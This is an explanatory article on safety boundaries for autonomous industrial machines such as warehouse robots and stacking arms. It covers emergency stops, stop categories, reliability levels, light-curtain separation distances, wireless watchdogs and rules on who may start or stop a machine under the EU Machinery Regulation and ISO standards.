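# Safety boundaries for autonomous industrial machines: local override, degraded operation and vendor remote access

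## What is a safety boundary on an autonomous machine?

A safety boundary is a limit on a machine's behaviour that neither its software nor anyone connected remotely can override while it is running, even to meet a production target. For example, a robot carrying a pallet through a warehouse stops when a person steps in front of it, even if the delivery is late. Engineers have long built such limits into presses, saws and conveyors. These limits are harder to enforce on autonomous machines because software now controls more of what the machine does, and much of that software runs elsewhere.

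Guidance from the University of York defines autonomous systems as those that can take decisions free from direct human control. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, defines autonomy more narrowly for mobile machines. A mobile machine is autonomous if it has a mode in which all its essential safety functions work throughout its travel and working area without an operator's permanent involvement. The legal test therefore concerns whether the machine can perform safety functions that once depended on a driver, such as preventing collisions, rather than how sophisticated its navigation is. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues say engineers should supplement established methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions, but do not need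 a new discipline.

### An example warehouse and its control stack

In a hypothetical warehouse that ships boxed goods, a dozen mobile robots, each carrying up to half a tonne, bring pallets along aisles that people also use. At the end of the aisles, a robot arm stacks boxes onto pallets inside a fence with one gate. A fleet server in the building assigns trips to the mobile robots. The robots' manufacturer uses its own cloud service to collect fault data from them and install software. Together, these computers form the control stack, the layers that determine what a machine does.

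Control is layered because its tasks run at different speeds. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes this pattern in systems from the Apollo missions to present-day robots. The top layer handles complex decisions, which take time to compute and so change slowly. Below it, trajectory planning runs at a moderate rate. Feedback control, at the bottom, has to correct errors as they arise, so it has time only for calculations that are "simple, fast, and rigid".

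In the warehouse, the bottom layer is the motor drive. It sets the current in a motor, typically correcting it thousands of times a second, and has no information about pallets or people. The next layer up is the local controller, a computer on board the mobile robot or in a cabinet beside the arm. It reads sensors, sends speed and position targets to the drives, and opens and closes the gripper, usually in cycles of a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds.

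The safety controller works alongside the local controller but is separate from it. Its builders design and assess it only for protective tasks, and it has few commands: stop, stay stopped, keep below a set speed, permit a restart. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) divides its work into detection, evaluation and reaction. In the Siemens reference design that the paper cites, an emergency stop button provides the detection, a fail-safe controller evaluates the signal, and two contactors (heavy electrical switches) react by cutting the power. The contactors sit between the supply and the motor, so once they have opened, a motion command from the planning software cannot drive the motor.

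Planning software chooses the path around a parked trolley or the order in which the arm stacks its boxes. It can request almost any movement, but it works more slowly than the control layers beneath it. *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (2025) gives the example of a robot in a maze whose planner runs once a second. A tracking layer beneath the planner kept the robot close enough to the plan by sampling at least twice a second, and higher rates improved its precision. With such a planner, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second would travel 1.2 metres between updates. Real planners are often quicker, but this kind of delay is why designers do not rely on them for the last metre before a person's legs.

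The fleet server commands whole trips. Many sites use a common message format for this, VDA 5050, which the German car industry's association publishes with its counterpart for machine builders. In VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), an order is a list of points and the stretches connecting them. The server releases some of these for driving and holds back the rest. It can also pause a robot, resume it, cancel its order or send it a new map. Messages travel over wireless links on a best-effort basis, so some may never arrive. A robot reports its condition whenever something relevant changes, and otherwise at least every 30 seconds. If the connection breaks, the robot keeps its order and drives on to the last released point. The fleet server is therefore poorly suited to any protection that has to work every time. The document expressly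 excludes safety requirements and warns against using it as a safety standard.

The vendor is at the top. Its engineers may read logs, change parameters or replace the software in any of the layers below, depending on the access that the site allows. They have no fixed cycle time, so a change may take minutes or wait for the night shift. A wrong parameter stays until somebody finds it, whereas a motor drive corrects a wrong current within a fraction of a millisecond.

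Security agencies sort industrial systems into numbered levels, from sensors and motors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. They call the part that monitors and controls physical equipment operational technology, or OT. The American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, issued joint guidance with partners in other countries on artificial intelligence in OT. They place predictive machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models mostly at levels 4 and 5. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because the models may make up plausible but false information.

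### Hazard, risk and the safe state

The European Union defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. A robot moving a half-tonne pallet is a hazard wherever it goes. Risk combines the probability of an injury with its severity, so the same robot poses less risk in an aisle that nobody enters than in one where people pick goods all day.

The manufacturer must assess the machine's risks before it goes on sale. The assessment starts by defining the machine's limits, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the stacking arm, this would include a worker climbing in through the pallet opening because the gate is a long walk away. The manufacturer then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk from each, decides whether that risk needs reducing, and if so removes the hazard or reduces the risk. The process is iterative because a new guard can create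 a new place to trap a hand. For autonomous machines, the assessment must also cover foreseeable changes in behaviour that evolves after the sale, and risks that arise only when several machines work as one installation, such as a mobile robot pushing a pallet into the arm's cell.

For the reduction itself the Regulation sets an order of priority:

1. Design the hazard out or, where that is impossible, design the risk down.
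2. Take protective measures against the risks that remain.
3. Inform users of whatever is left, including any need for training or protective equipment.

A mobile robot might pin someone against the racking. To prevent this, the designer might first make the aisle too wide for anyone to be caught in, or choose a motor too weak to drive the robot faster than walking pace. The next measure is a scanner that stops the robot when a person enters its path. Floor markings, flashing lights and training address the remaining risk. A manufacturer may not skip the scanner and rely on a warning sign just because the scanner costs more. This order makes sense because a wide aisle protects people even during a power cut, whereas a scanner needs working electronics and a sign works only if people read it, even when they are tired. The emergency stop button also depends on a person, and the Regulation treats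 it as a backup to other safeguards, never as a substitute.

A safety function is one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. The switch on the gate belongs to a safety function because, if it fails, a technician may be standing next to a moving arm. The barcode reader on the arm does not, since its failure only sends a box to the wrong town. Standards grade safety functions from level a to level e by how reliably they work.

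Every safety function is designed to bring the machine to a safe state, in which it endangers nobody, and hold it there. Most machinery is safe when it is stopped with the power off, a property that Ding and colleagues call fail-passive. The mobile robots in the warehouse work this way. *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary by the American standards institute ANSI, explains that a driverless truck needs brakes that act when the power supply is interrupted. But if the arm lifts boxes with a vacuum gripper, cutting all power could drop a heavy box on someone's foot, and the Regulation forbids a held piece to fall when the supply fails. The arm's safe state is therefore stopped, braked and still gripping. A two-legged robot falls over without power, so its safe state depends on a balance controller that keeps running.

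### Three boundaries, and how each can fail

**Local override** is the ability of a person at the machine to stop it or take control, whatever the software or a remote operator commands. Suppose one of the mobile robots halts with packing film around a wheel. A worker presses the pause button on its side and begins to pull the film out. A dispatcher in the office sees a paused robot blocking an aisle and sends the command to resume. If the site has configured the robot that way, the VDA interface allows a remote command to restart it after someone has paused it with a physical button, so the wheel turns while the worker's fingers are in it. Few people reaching for the nearest button will think about the difference between a pause and an emergency stop, but an emergency stop would have been safer here because the interface has a separate status for a manual emergency stop, which someone must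 acknowledge at the robot.

**Safe degraded operation** means that the machine stays safe when parts of it fail, either by stopping or by continuing with restrictions, such as a lower speed or a smaller area. The same interface gives a dirty laser scanner as an example of a warning, the mildest of its four error levels, under which a robot can continue its order. This is sensible if the scanner only helps the robot navigate. But if the same scanner also detects people, and the local controller treats missing measurements as empty floor, the robot drives on at full speed with no working protection. The Regulation instead requires the failure of a protective device to stop the moving parts or keep them from starting.

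**Restricted vendor access** limits what the maker, or any other outside firm, can read, change, move or disable through a remote connection. Here the failure may begin with a favour. The warehouse wants more throughput, and overnight an engineer at the vendor raises the robots' top speed from 1.2 to 1.8 metres per second. The distance that a robot needs to stop is roughly

*d = vt + v²/2a*

where *v* is its speed, *t* the time before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. With 0.3 seconds and 1 metre per second squared, as illustrative values, the distance grows from 1.08 to 2.16 metres. Half as much speed again has doubled it. If the scanner's stop zone reaches 1.5 metres, the robots were safe on Monday evening and on Tuesday morning they are not, though nothing about them looks different. The standard for driverless trucks addresses exactly this relation: according to ANSI, the brakes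 must be able to stop the truck within the range of its personnel detection. The Regulation adds that a connection to a remote device must not lead to a hazardous situation, and that the machine must record interventions in its software. The record would help an investigator on Tuesday afternoon. It would not stop the robot.

### What "non-negotiable" can mean

Engineers negotiated the 1.5-metre stop zone by weighing speed, floor friction, the severity of a collision and, no doubt, cost. The Regulation leaves them some room at this stage, since where the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet every safety objective in full, it requires the design to come as close as possible.

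Under the European Union's rules for control systems, the manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase. A safety boundary is non-negotiable in the sense that nobody can waive it during operation, though people set it beforehand and can change it through a new risk assessment. The ban covers only dangerous changes, so a shift leader can still slow the robots down for a school visit.

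This is different from a rule without exceptions. A technician who teaches the arm a new stacking pattern may have to stand inside the fence with the gate open, and the Regulation provides for running a machine with a guard removed or a protective device disabled. The selected mode must then do four things at once:

- disable all other control and operating modes;
- allow hazardous movement only while the technician keeps actuating a control;
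- allow it only under reduced risk, with no linked sequence of movements that could cause harm;
- prevent anything that touches or triggers a sensor from setting off a hazardous movement.

Where a machine cannot meet all four, the mode must activate other protective measures that make the working area safe. The designer sets this exception and its conditions for the machine in advance, and a production manager cannot add another later. The same division between design and operation applies to the emergency stop. Some machines need not have one, for instance where it would not lessen the risk, but on a machine that has one it must work at all times and in every mode.

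A limit fixed beforehand is only as good as the assessment behind it. If the assessors assumed that people in the aisles walk upright, a person lying on the floor to reach under a rack may be below the scanner's beam, and the machine will apply the mistaken limit every time. This is one reason to keep a person's power to intervene, but only to make the machine do less, since letting it do more requires going back to the assessment. The Regulation gives stop controls priority over start controls and requires that stopping be unimpeded, so someone who notices the error can always restrict the machine.

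### Where the rules come from

Four sets of rules come up often in this field. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 European directive, sets mandatory health and safety requirements for machinery sold or first used in the European Union. ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025) covers industrial robots in Part 1 and their integration into working cells in Part 2. Part 1 now includes cybersecurity where it affects robot safety. ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023) covers driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots but not remotely controlled trucks. A draft of its next edition, which DIN lists as *ISO/DIS 3691-4* (2026), was open for public comment until September 2026. IEC 62443 is a series of standards on the cybersecurity of industrial automation and control systems, with separate parts for the companies that run these systems, those that install and maintain them, and those that make the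 components.

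## How must a stop work for the person beside the machine?

The simplest local override is a button that stops the machine. Whoever presses it relies on a chain of mostly hidden parts to stop the machine quickly and keep it stopped. The arm that stacks boxes in the example warehouse has three kinds of stop. An operator uses the normal stop to end a shift or change a gripper. The protective stop triggers automatically when somebody breaks a beam of the light curtain, a row of infrared beams across the opening in the fence. The emergency stop is for danger that a person notices, such as a colleague's sleeve caught in the gripper.

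The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015) classes light curtains, pressure mats and laser scanners as protective devices, and states that a machine needs an emergency stop in addition to them. A light curtain reacts only when somebody crosses it, so a worker who sees a colleague trapped behind it needs a button to press. The curtain is still necessary because a person who has not noticed the arm coming will not press the button, which is why the Machinery Regulation treats the emergency stop as a backup.

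### From the button to standstill

ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops. Its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action trigger the stop, and that the stop override every other function in every operating mode without impairing other protection, such as the release of a trapped person. The machine must also be designed so that the person deciding whether to press the button need not consider the effects. For example, if a robot arm might be holding a box above someone's head, the designer must decide in advance what the gripper will do, because the person at the button won't have time to work it out.

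The usual device is a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. Its switch should have direct opening action, so the push itself forces the contacts apart without relying on a spring. A collar may protect the button from accidental knocks if it does not make the button harder to reach. The Commission's paper rejects the flap stop, a hinged cover with a red knob that some makers fit to small drilling machines, because the stop is unavailable if someone has left the flap open.

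Emergency stops take different forms on different machines. The European Commission's guide to the 2006 machinery directive mentions ropes along conveyors, and foot controls or bars for workers who may have both hands caught. It adds that a machine may need emergency stops inside the danger zone, where a trapped person could reach them. Although the guide covers the older directive, the new Regulation repeats that directive's text on starting and stopping almost word for word.

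In the Siemens reference design that Ding and colleagues use, pressing the button sets off the three steps described earlier:

1. **Detection.** The button signals through two channels, and an input module compares them. If they disagree, a wire or contact has probably failed.
2. **Evaluation.** The safety controller, which reads its inputs in a repeating cycle, switches off its outputs.
3. **Reaction.** Both contactors cut the power, although either would be enough alone. The controller monitors them, so it can detect one whose contacts have welded together.

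The arm then slows down under its brakes or by friction. Until it has stopped, it can still injure someone.

### Latching, reset and restart

The machine must not move again when the person lets go of the stop button. The European Union therefore requires the button to latch, so that the stop command continues until someone deliberately releases the button. It also forbids buttons that can latch without sending a stop command, because such a button would look pressed while the machine kept running.

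Releasing the stop button must only permit a restart, not cause one. A worker twists the button to unlatch it, presses a reset control so that the safety controller accepts commands again, and then presses start. Under ISO 13850, no start command may take effect on the stopped operations until the reset. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide by the German accident insurers to the main standard for safety controls, explains that the controller must check for a change in the reset signal. A taped-down reset button gives a constant signal, so it cannot clear each new stop by itself.

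A person can walk through a light curtain and stand between the beams and the arm, where the curtain no longer detects them. A colleague outside, seeing that the curtain is clear, can then press reset. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current standard on positioning safeguards, requires additional measures to prevent a restart wherever a person's whole body can fit inside the protected space. If nothing else detects people there, people inside must not be able to reach the reset control.

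Under section 1.2.3 of the Regulation's Annex III, a machine may start only when somebody deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose. The same rule applies to restarting after any stoppage, whatever its cause, and to significant changes in operating conditions, such as a higher speed. However, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazardous situation. Mobile robots routinely rely on this exception when they stop for a pedestrian and drive on once the way is clear. According to the Commission's guide, the exception holds only while the necessary protection is in place and working. It suits a scanner that continuously monitors the whole area in front of a robot much better than a light curtain that a person can walk through.

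An emergency stop always needs a person to release it, but this doesn't settle whether that person may be in a distant control room. The guide gives two reasons why stop controls take priority over start controls in section 1.2.4: one operator's start command must not override a stop from another workstation, and a stop must still work if the start control has jammed in the "on" position.

A technician who intends to reach into the gripper for maintenance should first disconnect the power at an isolating switch and lock the switch off. The Regulation requires lockable isolators where reconnecting the power could endanger someone. The emergency stop is not a safe substitute, and ISO 13850 states that it does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up.

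### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives the European definitions, and Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives very similar ones from the American standard NFPA 79.

In stop category 0, the machine loses power immediately and comes to rest without further control. This works for a slow roller conveyor that feeds boxes to the arm, because friction stops the rollers almost at once. It works badly for a heavy flywheel or an unbraked saw blade, which may keep turning for a long time. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of a drive manual, warns people to stay out of the area while an axis coasts down.

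In stop category 1, the machine uses its motors to slow down and loses power once it has stopped. A servo press brake, which bends sheet metal with a motor-driven beam, can stop this way. *Vertical recommendations for use* (2026), from the European group that deals with presses for cold metal, lists a category 1 stop among the conditions for certain brake designs. Another condition is safe torque off, which prevents the drive from producing any force.

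The slowing-down phase of a category 1 stop often relies on ordinary control equipment, and Schneider Electric's manual describes that phase as not safety-relevant. If the drive fails to slow the machine, the worker depends on the power cut, which comes after a fixed delay. A careful designer therefore assumes the machine may keep moving for the whole delay.

In stop category 2, the machine stops under control and the power stays on. The stacking arm might do this while it waits for an empty pallet, with its motors holding it in position so it can resume quickly. The Regulation calls this an operational stop and requires the machine to monitor and maintain the standstill, since a fault could set a powered arm moving. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's glossary entry, says that only categories 0 and 1 may be used for a shutdown in a dangerous situation. The Commission's guide is slightly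 less strict, because some components may need power after an emergency stop to keep parts from falling. Machines that would fall over or spill their load without power need a different solution.

### How reliable must the chain be?

A stop circuit can fail by stopping the machine for no reason, which wastes production time, or by leaving the machine running when somebody needs it to stop. Engineers call the second kind a dangerous failure and estimate how often it will happen in an hour. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 calls this figure the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour, or PFH.

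The performance level (PL) of a safety function depends partly on this figure. Level a allows up to 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, or one in ten thousand hours. Level e, the highest, requires fewer than 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million hours. Several properties determine the level:

- the architecture, for example whether there are two channels or one;
- the average time before a component fails dangerously;
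- the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself;
- the protection against a single cause, such as heat or moisture, that disables both channels.

The standard also calls its architectures "categories", numbered B and 1 to 4. These are unrelated to stop categories 0, 1 and 2.

The risk assessment, or the standard for a particular type of machine, determines which level a function needs. Not every emergency stop needs level e. Siemens' *Application manual SIRIUS Safety Integrated* describes emergency stop circuits from level c to level e.

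In the Siemens reference design, the failure rates under ISO 13849-1 are as follows.

| Part of the chain | Components | Dangerous failures per hour | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 12% |
| Evaluation | Safety controller, input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 68% |
| Reaction | Two monitored contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 20% |
| Total | | 7.36 × 10⁻⁹ | 100% |

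The rates are added together because the stop fails if any of the three parts fails. Ding and colleagues give the total as 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, which differs from the sum here because of rounding. This total is less than a thirteenth of the limit for level e, and each part also reaches level e on its own.

A rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous operation. If a manufacturer sells ten thousand such circuits and all of them run continuously, one would fail dangerously about every year and a half.

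The calculated failure rate is not accurate to three significant figures. Under a parallel standard, IEC 62061, the same design has a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁸, about 70% higher. Most of the difference comes from the contactors, whose failure rate is five times as high under that standard. The IEC calculation is based on a cautious assumption that a tenth of failures affect both channels at once. The design still reaches the highest grade it needs, but it would be a mistake to compare two products by the last digit of their failure rates.

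The sum also leaves out human errors, such as an electrician wiring the button to the wrong contactors or a designer forgetting a second motor. ISO 13849-1 addresses such errors through planning, reviews and tests, and its new edition requires an explicit functional safety plan. The standard also assumes that people or events trigger the safety function more than once a year, which is a good reason to test a button that nobody has pressed since the machine arrived.

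### How far away must a light curtain be?

A perfectly reliable light curtain is useless if a person can reach the arm before it stops. The designer therefore has to calculate a separation distance between the curtain and the hazard. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, by a maker of safety equipment, the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 uses this formula:

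*S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z*

*S* is the separation distance, *K* is the speed at which the person approaches, and *T* is the time from when the beam is broken until the danger ends. *D<sub>DS</sub>* allows for how far a hand or arm can reach before the curtain detects it. *Z* covers application-specific effects such as measurement error or weakening brakes. Ding and colleagues use the older form, *S = KT + C*, with a single allowance *C*.

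Suppose the arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop. The calculation starts with 2 metres per second, the standard speed of a reaching hand, which gives 1 metre. Because this is more than 0.5 metres, the designer may use the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second instead, provided that the result does not fall below 0.5 metres:

*1.6 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.8 m*

The older formula adds an allowance of 8 × (*d* − 14) millimetres to this distance, where *d* is the size of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. For a curtain that detects objects as small as 30 millimetres, this adds 128 millimetres and brings the distance to about 0.93 metres. According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, the new edition bases the allowance on whether a person can reach over, through or under the beams.

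Now suppose that worn brakes or an added slow network link make stopping take 0.2 seconds longer. The basic distance grows by 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 metres, from 0.8 to 1.12 metres. If nobody moves the curtain, a person walking in can reach the arm 0.2 seconds before it stops. This is why a designer who measures the stopping time has to use the longest of ten measurements, not their average.

Most of the stopping delay is usually mechanical. In the test cell that Ding and colleagues built around a two-legged robot, the curtain took 11 milliseconds to react, the input module up to 10 and the safety controller up to 40. The robot itself took 0.3 to 1 second to stop. Faster electronics would save little time there, but a lower walking speed might save much more.

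Because a mobile robot keeps moving while it stops, the 2024 edition adds a term for the distance it covers. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot in the earlier example travels 1.08 metres in the 1.5 seconds it takes to stop. A person walking towards it covers 2.4 metres in that time, so the two need 3.48 metres between them before allowances. After the overnight speed increase to 1.8 metres per second, they would need 5.52 metres.

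The 1.5-metre stop zone was therefore long enough for a person standing still but too short for someone who kept walking towards the robot. A standard for a specific type of machine takes precedence over ISO 13855, and the rule for driverless trucks described earlier compares the truck's braking distance with its detection range. That rule relies partly on the pedestrian, who will normally see the robot and stop. ISO 13855 does not cover people who are running, jumping or falling, or children under 14.

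### Why the stop should not depend on planning software

The arm needs a stop circuit separate from the planning software because a person relies on the stop, and the software would be a less reliable way to provide it. The planner can stop the arm more gently, though. It has data on what the gripper is holding and could put the box down first.

A planner that updates once a second could take up to a second to register the stop button, which means another 1.6 metres of travel at walking speed. Learned planners have a related problem. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that use learned models, that the surroundings keep changing during computation, so a target may be outdated before the robot acts on it. One remedy is to carry out earlier actions while the model computes the next ones. This helps a robot pick up cups smoothly, but those earlier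 actions should not continue after somebody presses a stop button.

Reliability is a larger problem. Suppose the planning computer freezes once in 10,000 hours, or a little less than once a year in continuous operation. Many businesses would accept that from ordinary software, but it is a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. Adding the computer to the Siemens chain would make the chain's total failure rate more than 13,000 times higher. The stop would then fail to meet even level a, although the button, safety controller and contactors were as reliable as before.

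A designer who claims that the planner is far better than this would still have to demonstrate it, and DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. People also often press the stop button because the planner has made a mistake, and a stop that runs through the planner is least dependable in those cases.

The planner can still help, as long as the stop does not depend on it. Ding and colleagues gave their robot an extra obstacle stop based on a laser sensor, which can add stops without preventing others, and deliberately left it out of their safety argument. In a category 1 stop, the safety controller can likewise request a gentle stop from the ordinary control system, then cut the power after a fixed time whether or not the gentle stop worked.

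### Wireless stop devices

A technician who walks around a large machine may carry a stop button on a handheld control unit. If the unit is wired, the safest design has the button break a circuit, so that a cut cable also stops the machine. A radio link has no circuit to break, so silence could mean that all is well, that the battery is flat or that a steel rack is blocking the signal.

The usual solution is to make the machine depend on regular messages. PROFIsafe, the protocol that Ding and colleagues use between their safety controller and their robot, numbers each message and checks it for corruption. Each valid message restarts a timer called a watchdog, and the robot stops if the timer runs out. Losing the link therefore stops the robot, as a stop command would, which is one way to satisfy the Regulation's rule that a failure in wireless control must not lead to a hazardous situation.

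Ding and colleagues interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each: they switched off the access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired uplink and stopped the safety controller. The robot reached a stable standstill after 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials. This result is encouraging, but twelve trials with one robot and one access point are weak evidence of how robots would stop in a warehouse full of steel racks, where they move from one access point to another. The researchers left the effects of packet loss and the frequency of unnecessary stops to a later study.

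A short watchdog timeout stops the machine sooner but also reacts to harmless interruptions, while each additional tenth of a second adds 16 centimetres to the separation distance. In the test cell, messages normally took 30 to 39 milliseconds, and the watchdog allowed up to 192. Ding and colleagues calculate a worst-case response of about 1.1 seconds, but the upper values in their timing table give that result only if the radio link is working normally. If a message is lost and the robot has to wait for the watchdog, the response takes about 1.27 seconds. A walking person covers about 25 centimetres more in the extra time, so a designer who places a curtain should use the longer figure.

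The machine must stay stopped when the connection returns, because the Regulation forbids an unexpected start after a communication failure. ISO 13850 has a separate clause on resetting emergency stops from cableless control stations. Cableless control has its own European standard, EN 62745, which iTeh's *EN ISO 13850:2015* lists among the documents that refer to the emergency stop standard.

Once a technician has properly signed off a handheld unit and put it on a shelf, the machine no longer checks for its messages. If a visitor then grabs the unit in an emergency and presses its red button, the machine will not stop, and a watchdog cannot prevent this. Wired buttons in fixed places avoid this confusion, so it makes sense to use the wireless button in addition to them.

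### How far should one button reach?

ISO 13850 uses the term "span of control" for the part of the machinery that a particular emergency stop affects. The span is usually obvious on a single press, but in a warehouse with a dozen robots, designers have to decide which of them each stop affects.

At a minimum, section 1.2.4.4 of the Regulation requires that, where machines work together, a stop control can stop all related equipment whose continued operation could be dangerous. If a worker presses the stop button at the stacking arm because someone is injured, the conveyor that feeds the arm must stop too, or boxes will pile up and fall on whoever is helping. The same applies to a mobile robot about to bring a pallet into the cell.

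Stopping the whole fleet every time would meet this minimum, and nobody would have to know which button belongs to which machine. But a dozen robots with half-tonne loads would halt wherever they were, perhaps in front of an emergency exit or in the path of a first-aider. Workers might also hesitate to stop the entire warehouse, which would defeat the purpose of a control they are supposed to use without weighing the consequences.

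The alternative is to divide the site into zones. The Commission's guide accepts this for linked machines under two conditions. The zones must be clearly defined, with a clear indication of which machines belong to each, and machines still running in one zone must not endanger people in another zone that has stopped.

Mobile robots make both conditions harder to meet because they move between zones. A sign on a wall can show that a button stops "aisle 4", but the robots in aisle 4 change from minute to minute. The system has to track which robots are there and keep others from entering. The ordinary fleet server is unsuitable because its messages may not arrive. The zone stop needs a supervised safety link like the one with the watchdog, or a physical barrier at the end of the aisle.

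For the example warehouse, a reasonable arrangement would have stop buttons with three spans. The button on a mobile robot stops that robot, and the other robots' scanners protect the person crouching beside it. A button at the end of each aisle stops everything in the aisle and closes it to further traffic. The button at the arm stops the arm, its conveyor and any robot at the entrance to the cell. A button for the whole site could be useful in a fire, but only if the robots clear the exits before stopping. A robot that keeps driving after somebody presses a red button will surprise people, so it would be better to give this function a different control and name.

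## Who is in control when local staff, remote operators and software disagree?

In the example warehouse, the same robot can receive commands from the person beside it, a dispatcher in the office, a supervisor in another town and the fleet server, and these commands will eventually conflict. What a command does matters more than who sent it. Anyone may stop the machine, but only identified people may start it, restart it or disable its protection, and they must meet set conditions.

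| Action | Who may do it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the machine | Anyone who can reach a stop control, a remote supervisor, any safety device | None |
| Release an emergency stop | A person, by a deliberate action | The danger is over, and the release starts nothing |
| Start or restart | Whoever has the active control position, or the control system in automatic mode | No hazardous situation results |
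| Start an autonomous mobile machine from a distance | Its supervisor | A view of the area and working protective devices |
| Run the machine with a guard open | Someone with the key or code for that mode | A control that the person keeps holding, and reduced risk |
| Reconnect the energy after maintenance | The person who locked it off | Everyone is out |

### Why starting needs more authority than stopping

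A mistaken stop usually delays work by a few minutes, but someone can lose a hand in a mistaken start. Starting a machine also takes more knowledge than stopping it. A passer-by who sees one danger has enough reason to stop the machine, but rarely knows enough to start it, because that requires knowing that nobody is in danger anywhere the machine can reach, including behind a rack or on the far side of a conveyor.

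Control engineers build this difference into the logic. The stacking arm may move only if four things are true at once:

*movement = right mode AND start command AND protective devices clear AND no stop active*

Adding a stop button cannot set the arm moving, because it only adds another way to make this expression false, whereas adding a start button makes a mistimed start command more likely. But having many stop buttons leads to more unnecessary stops, and workers who clear several a day may begin to reset the machine without looking around first. The argument also assumes that standing still is safe, which is not true of every machine.

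Most of the binding rules are in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. Section 1.2.2 covers machines with several control positions, such as a panel outside the fence and a handheld unit inside it. Using one position must disable the others, except for their stop controls and emergency stops. From each position, the operator must be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts, early enough for people to leave or prevent the start. The warning is the weakest option because it does little to help somebody who is trapped or wearing ear protection.

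The stop rules have a gap for mobile machines. Section 3.3.3 exempts their travelling function from section 1.2.4, which requires emergency stops and gives stop controls priority over start controls; separate braking requirements apply to driving instead. The Regulation still forbids any control system from preventing a stop that somebody has already commanded, but the reasons for fitting an emergency stop button to a mobile robot come more from standards and good practice than from the Regulation. DGUV's *Automated driving vehicles on company premises* (2026) recommends emergency stops on such vehicles even where the law does not require them.

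### The mode selector and the single point of control

A machine's operating mode determines which commands it accepts. For industrial robots, ISO sets requirements for automatic, manual reduced-speed and manual high-speed modes. The mode selector must lock in each position and allow only one mode per position. A technician typically turns a key to "manual", takes it out and carries it into the cell. Under section 1.2.5 of the Regulation, the selected mode overrides everything except the emergency stop, so the automatic program cannot take over while the technician is inside.

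An access code may replace the key. Codes are convenient on a large site because each technician can have different rights and the system can record who used each code. But a colleague with a valid code might switch the arm back to automatic while the technician is still inside. A key in the technician's pocket prevents this. A site that relies on codes needs another safeguard that the technician alone controls, such as a padlock on the gate.

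Single point of control means that only one control station can start or move the machine at a time. When the technician takes control with the teach pendant, the handheld unit for programming the arm, a start command from the office must have no effect. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, explains that the person teaching a robot may be within its reach, and that in a large, complex installation someone could activate the wrong function. That person must therefore also control the associated equipment, which in the warehouse includes the conveyor that feeds the arm. The worker in the earlier example, who paused a mobile robot to pull packing film out of its wheel, lacked this protection because the robot still accepted the dispatcher's command to resume.

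ISO 10218-1, *Robotics* (2025), lists single point of control among the robot's safety functions. Single point of control therefore has to work as dependably as the other safety functions, and a record in the fleet server's database of who has control would hardly be enough.

*Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), an article by the component maker IDEC, lists local control, remote control and single point of control as a new section in the second part of the standard (ISO, 2025). The final draft also has a clause on local and remote control under control functions, and an entry on remote interventions under the instruction handbook. The integrator who builds the cell therefore has to decide where commands may come from, and the people who work there should be able to look it up. The second part does not cover the mobility of robots on driverless trucks or other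 mobile platforms, so it helps to decide who controls the stacking arm but not who controls the mobile robots.

### Working within reach of the machine

A technician teaching the arm a new stacking pattern has to stand next to it while it moves. The teach pendant therefore has a three-position enabling switch, for which ISO refers to a separate standard, IEC 60947-5-8. The arm can move only while the technician holds the switch in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops it. A frightened person may drop the pendant or clench it, and a two-position switch would let the arm keep moving if they clenched it. To move the arm, the technician also has to press a direction key while holding the switch.

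The switch is useful only if the technician has time to react, which is why the arm's speed is reduced. Suppose a person takes 0.7 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.5 seconds to stop. In that time, the arm travels at most 30 centimetres at 0.25 metres per second, but at 2 metres per second it could travel 2.4 metres, which is further than most people can jump back. A second technician in the cell cannot control the first one's switch, so each person inside should have their own.

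Lockout suits work that does not require the machine to move. The technician padlocks the isolating switch in the off position, releases any stored energy, and then tries to start the machine as a check. Software cannot close the switch while the padlock holds it open. If three people go in, each fits a personal padlock, and the machine stays off until the last of them has come out.

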